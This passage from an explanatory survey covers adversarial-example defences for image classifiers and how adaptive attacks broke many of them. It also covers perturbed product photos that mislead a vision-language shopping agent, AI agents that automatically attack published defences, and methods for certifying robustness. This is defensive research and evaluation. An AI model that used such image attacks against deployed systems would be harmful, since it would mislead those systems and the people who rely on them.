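| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
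| Best of five image filters | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

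### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but still overestimated how robust the defences were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, all proposed by researchers who had tried to design adaptive attacks against them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tuned to a particular defence.

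Carlini and Wagner's attack on the random detector shows how easily a tester hoping for a robust defence can stop too early. They first used the combined score that had worked against other detectors, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They looked for the reason and found that the detector measured variation in the probabilities, whose slopes differ too much in size for the search to work well. They then sampled several random versions of the network and looked for an image that all of them gave the target label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

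The same mistake recurred in 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The defence did well under AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as parts of the target class, which seemed to show that the network used the same features as people. Later that year, a team including Carlini and Tramèr found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques then removed most of the robustness.

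### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models have revived the idea of cleaning the input. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Enough noise hides the perturbation, and the diffusion model then produces a plausible image. The existing classifier does not need retraining. Because the process is random and has many steps, an attacker has difficulty obtaining useful gradients, but later attacks designed for such purifiers lowered their reported robustness.

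*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purifiers on the inputs to an AI agent that shops on web pages. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a page. The attacker changed each pixel value in the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. Lin and colleagues first attacked the model without taking the defence into account, then attacked the model and defence together. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent chose correctly.

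| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages, in points | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, more noise in one region | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same method, stronger noise elsewhere | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise alone | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

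JPEG compression and random noise lost most of their protection once the attacker knew about them. The diffusion purifiers kept much more, but their figures in the last column are only upper bounds, as Lin and colleagues point out. Their attack averaged over two random draws per step, whereas Athalye and colleagues had used ten against a simpler random defence. It is therefore most important to recheck the 80.8% with a stronger attack. The sample was also small, so the 57.5% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 45% to 70%.

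One purifier estimates from each image how much noise to add. Like the detectors, it depends on attacks leaving recognisable traces. On pages with a smooth, blotchy perturbation, it estimated almost the same noise level for the altered photograph as for the original. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the estimated level kept 56.7% of choices correct, while a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0% correct.

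Purification can also destroy details the agent needs to see. The diffusion model works on 256×256-pixel images, and existing purifiers shrink every input to that size. This lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points.

### What a sound test requires

A claim of robustness needs to be specific enough to refute. Athalye and colleagues suggest stating the accuracy, norm, budget and attacker's knowledge together, and releasing the code and the trained network. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested came without code, so the pair had to rebuild those seven. The claim should not depend on an artificial limit on the attacker's computation, because a network is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

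The adaptive attack comes after the defence is complete. If the inventors change the defence in response, they need a new attack, for the same reason that they cannot tune a network on its test set. They also have to combine the results of their attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the network on the first 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, and so does the average of the two results, but an attacker who tries both fools the network on all 100 images.

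Even a well-planned robustness test can fail because of faulty software. AttackBench, a comparison of attack implementations by Cinà and colleagues, plots how a network's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows and measures the gap between each attack's curve and the best result of all the attacks combined. Some implementations in public libraries crashed under certain conditions or numbered the labels incorrectly. Many libraries also return the last perturbation the attack reached instead of the best one it found. A developer who used a weak version of APGD could unknowingly report a much too favourable result.

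Researchers have known most of these rules since 2018, yet Rando and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many evaluations still lack rigour. This is partly because one successful attack refutes a defence, while its inventor has to show that every possible attack fails. Inventors also have little incentive to look hard for an attack that would make their work unpublishable.

### Language models that attack defences

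Most defences will never be properly tested if each test takes an expert days of work. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents could do this work. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness. For each defence, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

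In March 2025, an agent using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the teaching versions, defeating 75% of them, but it defeated only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and defeated 11 of 51 (21%). It got 31 defences running, obtained gradients from 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and extended that attack to many steps on the 11 it defeated. Masked gradients stopped it in several cases. In one, it replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient that was useless for an attack.

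No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. An agent's failure is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. A successful attack is better evidence that a defence is weak, although Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings.

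In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together defeated 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone defeated 79% and 30%. Those models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. By March 2026, agents could also devise new attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that the agents' methods outperformed more than thirty existing methods against language models. The conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks may therefore not hold much longer.

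## Proofs of robustness and what they leave out

When every known attack on an image fails, a stronger one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one input. It is a proof that the network gives the same answer everywhere within a stated distance R of the input x:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

Mathematicians call this set of inputs a ball, although in the L∞ norm it is a cube. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a program that labels every image "cat" has a valid certificate of unlimited radius at every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate that covers the whole budget.

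A certificate for one photograph does not cover the next, but a system can compute a new certificate for each input it receives. If an attacker has already altered that input by no more than R, the original image lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer.

### Interval bounds worked by hand

Instead of checking the images in a ball one by one, a computer can track a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose a layer computes Wz + b, and each value in z lies within some radius of a known centre. Then

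new centre = W · old centre + b

new radius = |W| · old radius

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For a ReLU, the computer applies the function to both limits. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits the method to Gowal and colleagues.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units that answers "yes" when its score is positive:

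h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score = h₂ − h₁

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 1.0 and the score is 0.8. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, each unit can change by up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which proves that the answer stays "yes".

With a budget of 0.25, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit on the score is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the proof fails even though the network is still safe. h₁ reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is at its highest, and h₂ falls to 0.5 only when x₁ is at its lowest, so the two can't happen together. The true minimum of the score is 0.3. An attacker needs a budget of 0.4 to bring the score down to zero, but IBP can certify only budgets below 0.2.

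IBP's bounds get looser with every layer. Suppose each layer replaces two values u and v with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, and added constants keep both results positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers restore the original values, apart from the constants, so after ten layers the true range of each value is as wide as it was at the start. IBP widens the interval by a factor of √2 per layer, so after ten layers its interval is 32 times too wide.

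For this reason IBP proves almost nothing about deep networks trained in the usual way. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow. Developers also bound the differences between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores directly, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes.

### Exact verification

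Better bounds keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. At a budget of 0.25, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.7. Over that range, the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two end points:

h₁ ≤ 0.7 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)

Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂, and therefore

score ≥ 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21

With x₁ at least 0.35 and x₂ at least 0.15, the score is at least 0.15. This bound proves the answer, which IBP could not do, though it is only half the true minimum.

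An exact method splits the problem at the uncertain unit. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ < x₂, h₁ is zero and the score is h₂, which is at least 0.5. The minimum is therefore 0.3. But each uncertain unit can double the number of cases. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Branch-and-bound programs reduce the work by computing a quick bound for each case and splitting only the cases it does not settle.

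*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

Most of the networks were small by current standards. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and their perturbation budget was only 1/255. The largest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image, so the result does not translate into a certified accuracy.

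Six convolutional networks that Kaulen trained for the competition with recent certified training methods are a better guide to certified accuracy. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each.

| Data set and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
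| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

By comparison, the adversarially trained transformer of Wu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 75.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The gap between 75.0% and the certified network's 35.5% comes almost entirely from training the certified network to be easy to verify, which also lowers its clean accuracy by almost 40 points. Loose verification explains very little of the gap, because the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. The transformer may be robust on most of the images that AutoAttack failed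 to make it misclassify, but this would be hard to prove, since verification is difficult even for much smaller networks trained for the purpose.

The verifier matters more at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could still be the more robust of the two because the verifier left 14.3% of its images undecided.

### Networks with a bounded slope

A developer can also design a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. If the network's list of scores has a Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation δ moves that list by at most L‖δ‖₂. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, which gives the certificate

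R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Computing R takes a single pass through the network if L is known. Computing the exact L of an existing network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so developers multiply the constants of the layers instead. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, which makes the resulting certificates useless even if the network never increases the distance between two images by that factor.

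Designers therefore give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, usually by making its weight matrix orthogonal, so that the layer rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. This limits what the network can learn and makes training slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet.

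Hu and colleagues trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. They updated each matrix by small rotations, which keep it orthogonal, and replaced convolutions with shifts that move part of the data one position sideways, up or down. They justify the shifts by proving that a convolution on a single channel whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks, and it kept improving as the models grew.

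### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, however large. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, labels each copy with f, and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues first used this method to prove robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius around the image within which the label counts can guarantee that the returned label stays the same.

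Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The proof has to hold for the worst classifier with this property. In that classifier, the region labelled A contains a share p of the noise around x but as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. It therefore consists of the points where the first noise is densest relative to the second. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker has moved the image by δ,

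probability of class A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The same formula gave the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. Smoothing doesn't need this assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, and f itself may still fail under a tiny perturbation.

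With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of that length evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each value changes by 1.16/388, or 0.003. This is about 0.76/255, less than the smallest step an image file can store. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same perturbation length changes each value by 5.3/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work in which L2 certificates converted to L∞ in this way matched or beat the best L∞ results of the time.

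Certifying 8/255 on the ImageNet picture would require an L2 radius of 12.2. At p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 5.2, about five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise an image with that much noise added.

Changing the shape of the noise does not help much for the L∞ norm in high dimensions, although Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Suppose the noise is independent in each of d values, with standard deviation σ, and the attacker raises every value by ε. The classifier f might use only the average of the values. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, while the attack shifts the average by ε. If ε is several times σ/√d, f can assign nearly all noisy copies of the original image to class A and almost no noisy copies of the altered one. A certificate based only on the votes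 must hold for every classifier that could produce them, including this f, so σ has to grow roughly in proportion to ε√d.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the noise, the L2 radius doubles. But √d also doubles, so the certified L∞ budget, which is the L2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

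Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. To certify one ImageNet picture, Cohen and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds. They estimated a cautious lower limit on p from the votes, which left at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius is at most 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier then gave no label for 12% of the test pictures.

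Noise strong enough for a large radius also hides details that the classifier needs, even when developers train it on noisy images.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

A certificate guarantees that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the ball, but if the true function changes inside the ball, that answer is wrong for some of the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues searched for such inputs near MNIST digits. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if people see a new class in it but the network keeps its old answer.

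Their automated procedure finds the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changes the original to look more like it, within an L∞ limit. One member of the team also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

| L∞ budget | Successful, automated | Successful, by hand |
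|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the automatically generated images to which people had given a new label. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of these images, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations of that size gave it to none. At 0.4, the rates were 51% and 16%.

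One classifier with valid certificates at 0.4 often disagreed with people about the altered digits. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated images, including most of those in which people saw a new digit.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains few digits that lie between two classes. A network can also rely on patterns that are too robust. For example, Tramèr and colleagues mention that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

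Smaller perturbation budgets reduce the problem in photographs but don't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and people still misread several hundred images from the same dataset that Bartoldson and colleagues had attacked at 8/255. No single budget suits every image, because some images are much closer than others to a picture of a different class.

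### Changes outside the ball

Many ordinary changes to a picture far exceed a budget of 8/255. Turning it by a few degrees moves its edges, and a pixel next to an edge can change from black to white. Printed patches exceed the budget too. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked commercial vision-language models, note that attackers can often succeed with stickers or unusual inputs, without hiding the change. A network may also have a large certified radius around a picture of an object that belongs to none of its classes.

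Verification tools can handle other kinds of change that can be described mathematically. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned movements of a camera in a room. The researchers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take during the movement, and the tools had to check every image within those limits. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4,000 of a degree.

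Another set used a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The tools had to prove that a classifier recognised every version within a certain range, and the best settled all 72 problems. These proofs cover only the slants that the generative model can produce, and real handwriting may vary in other ways.

For text, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues contributed a set of problems based on sentences that people might send to a chatbot. A language model turned each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing those lists. The tools then checked whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving that the answer stayed the same in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. However, a new rewording may fall outside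 the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language among the field's research gaps.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and software libraries. If a proof shows that the correct class leads by only a millionth, rounding in the deployed network can reverse the answer. The verifier rounds too, and may compute a lower limit on this lead that is slightly too high. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

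Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on the input, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

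Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect because it was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, many due to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

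The organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the right answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, they aim to require every tool to supply full proofs that a separate program can check.
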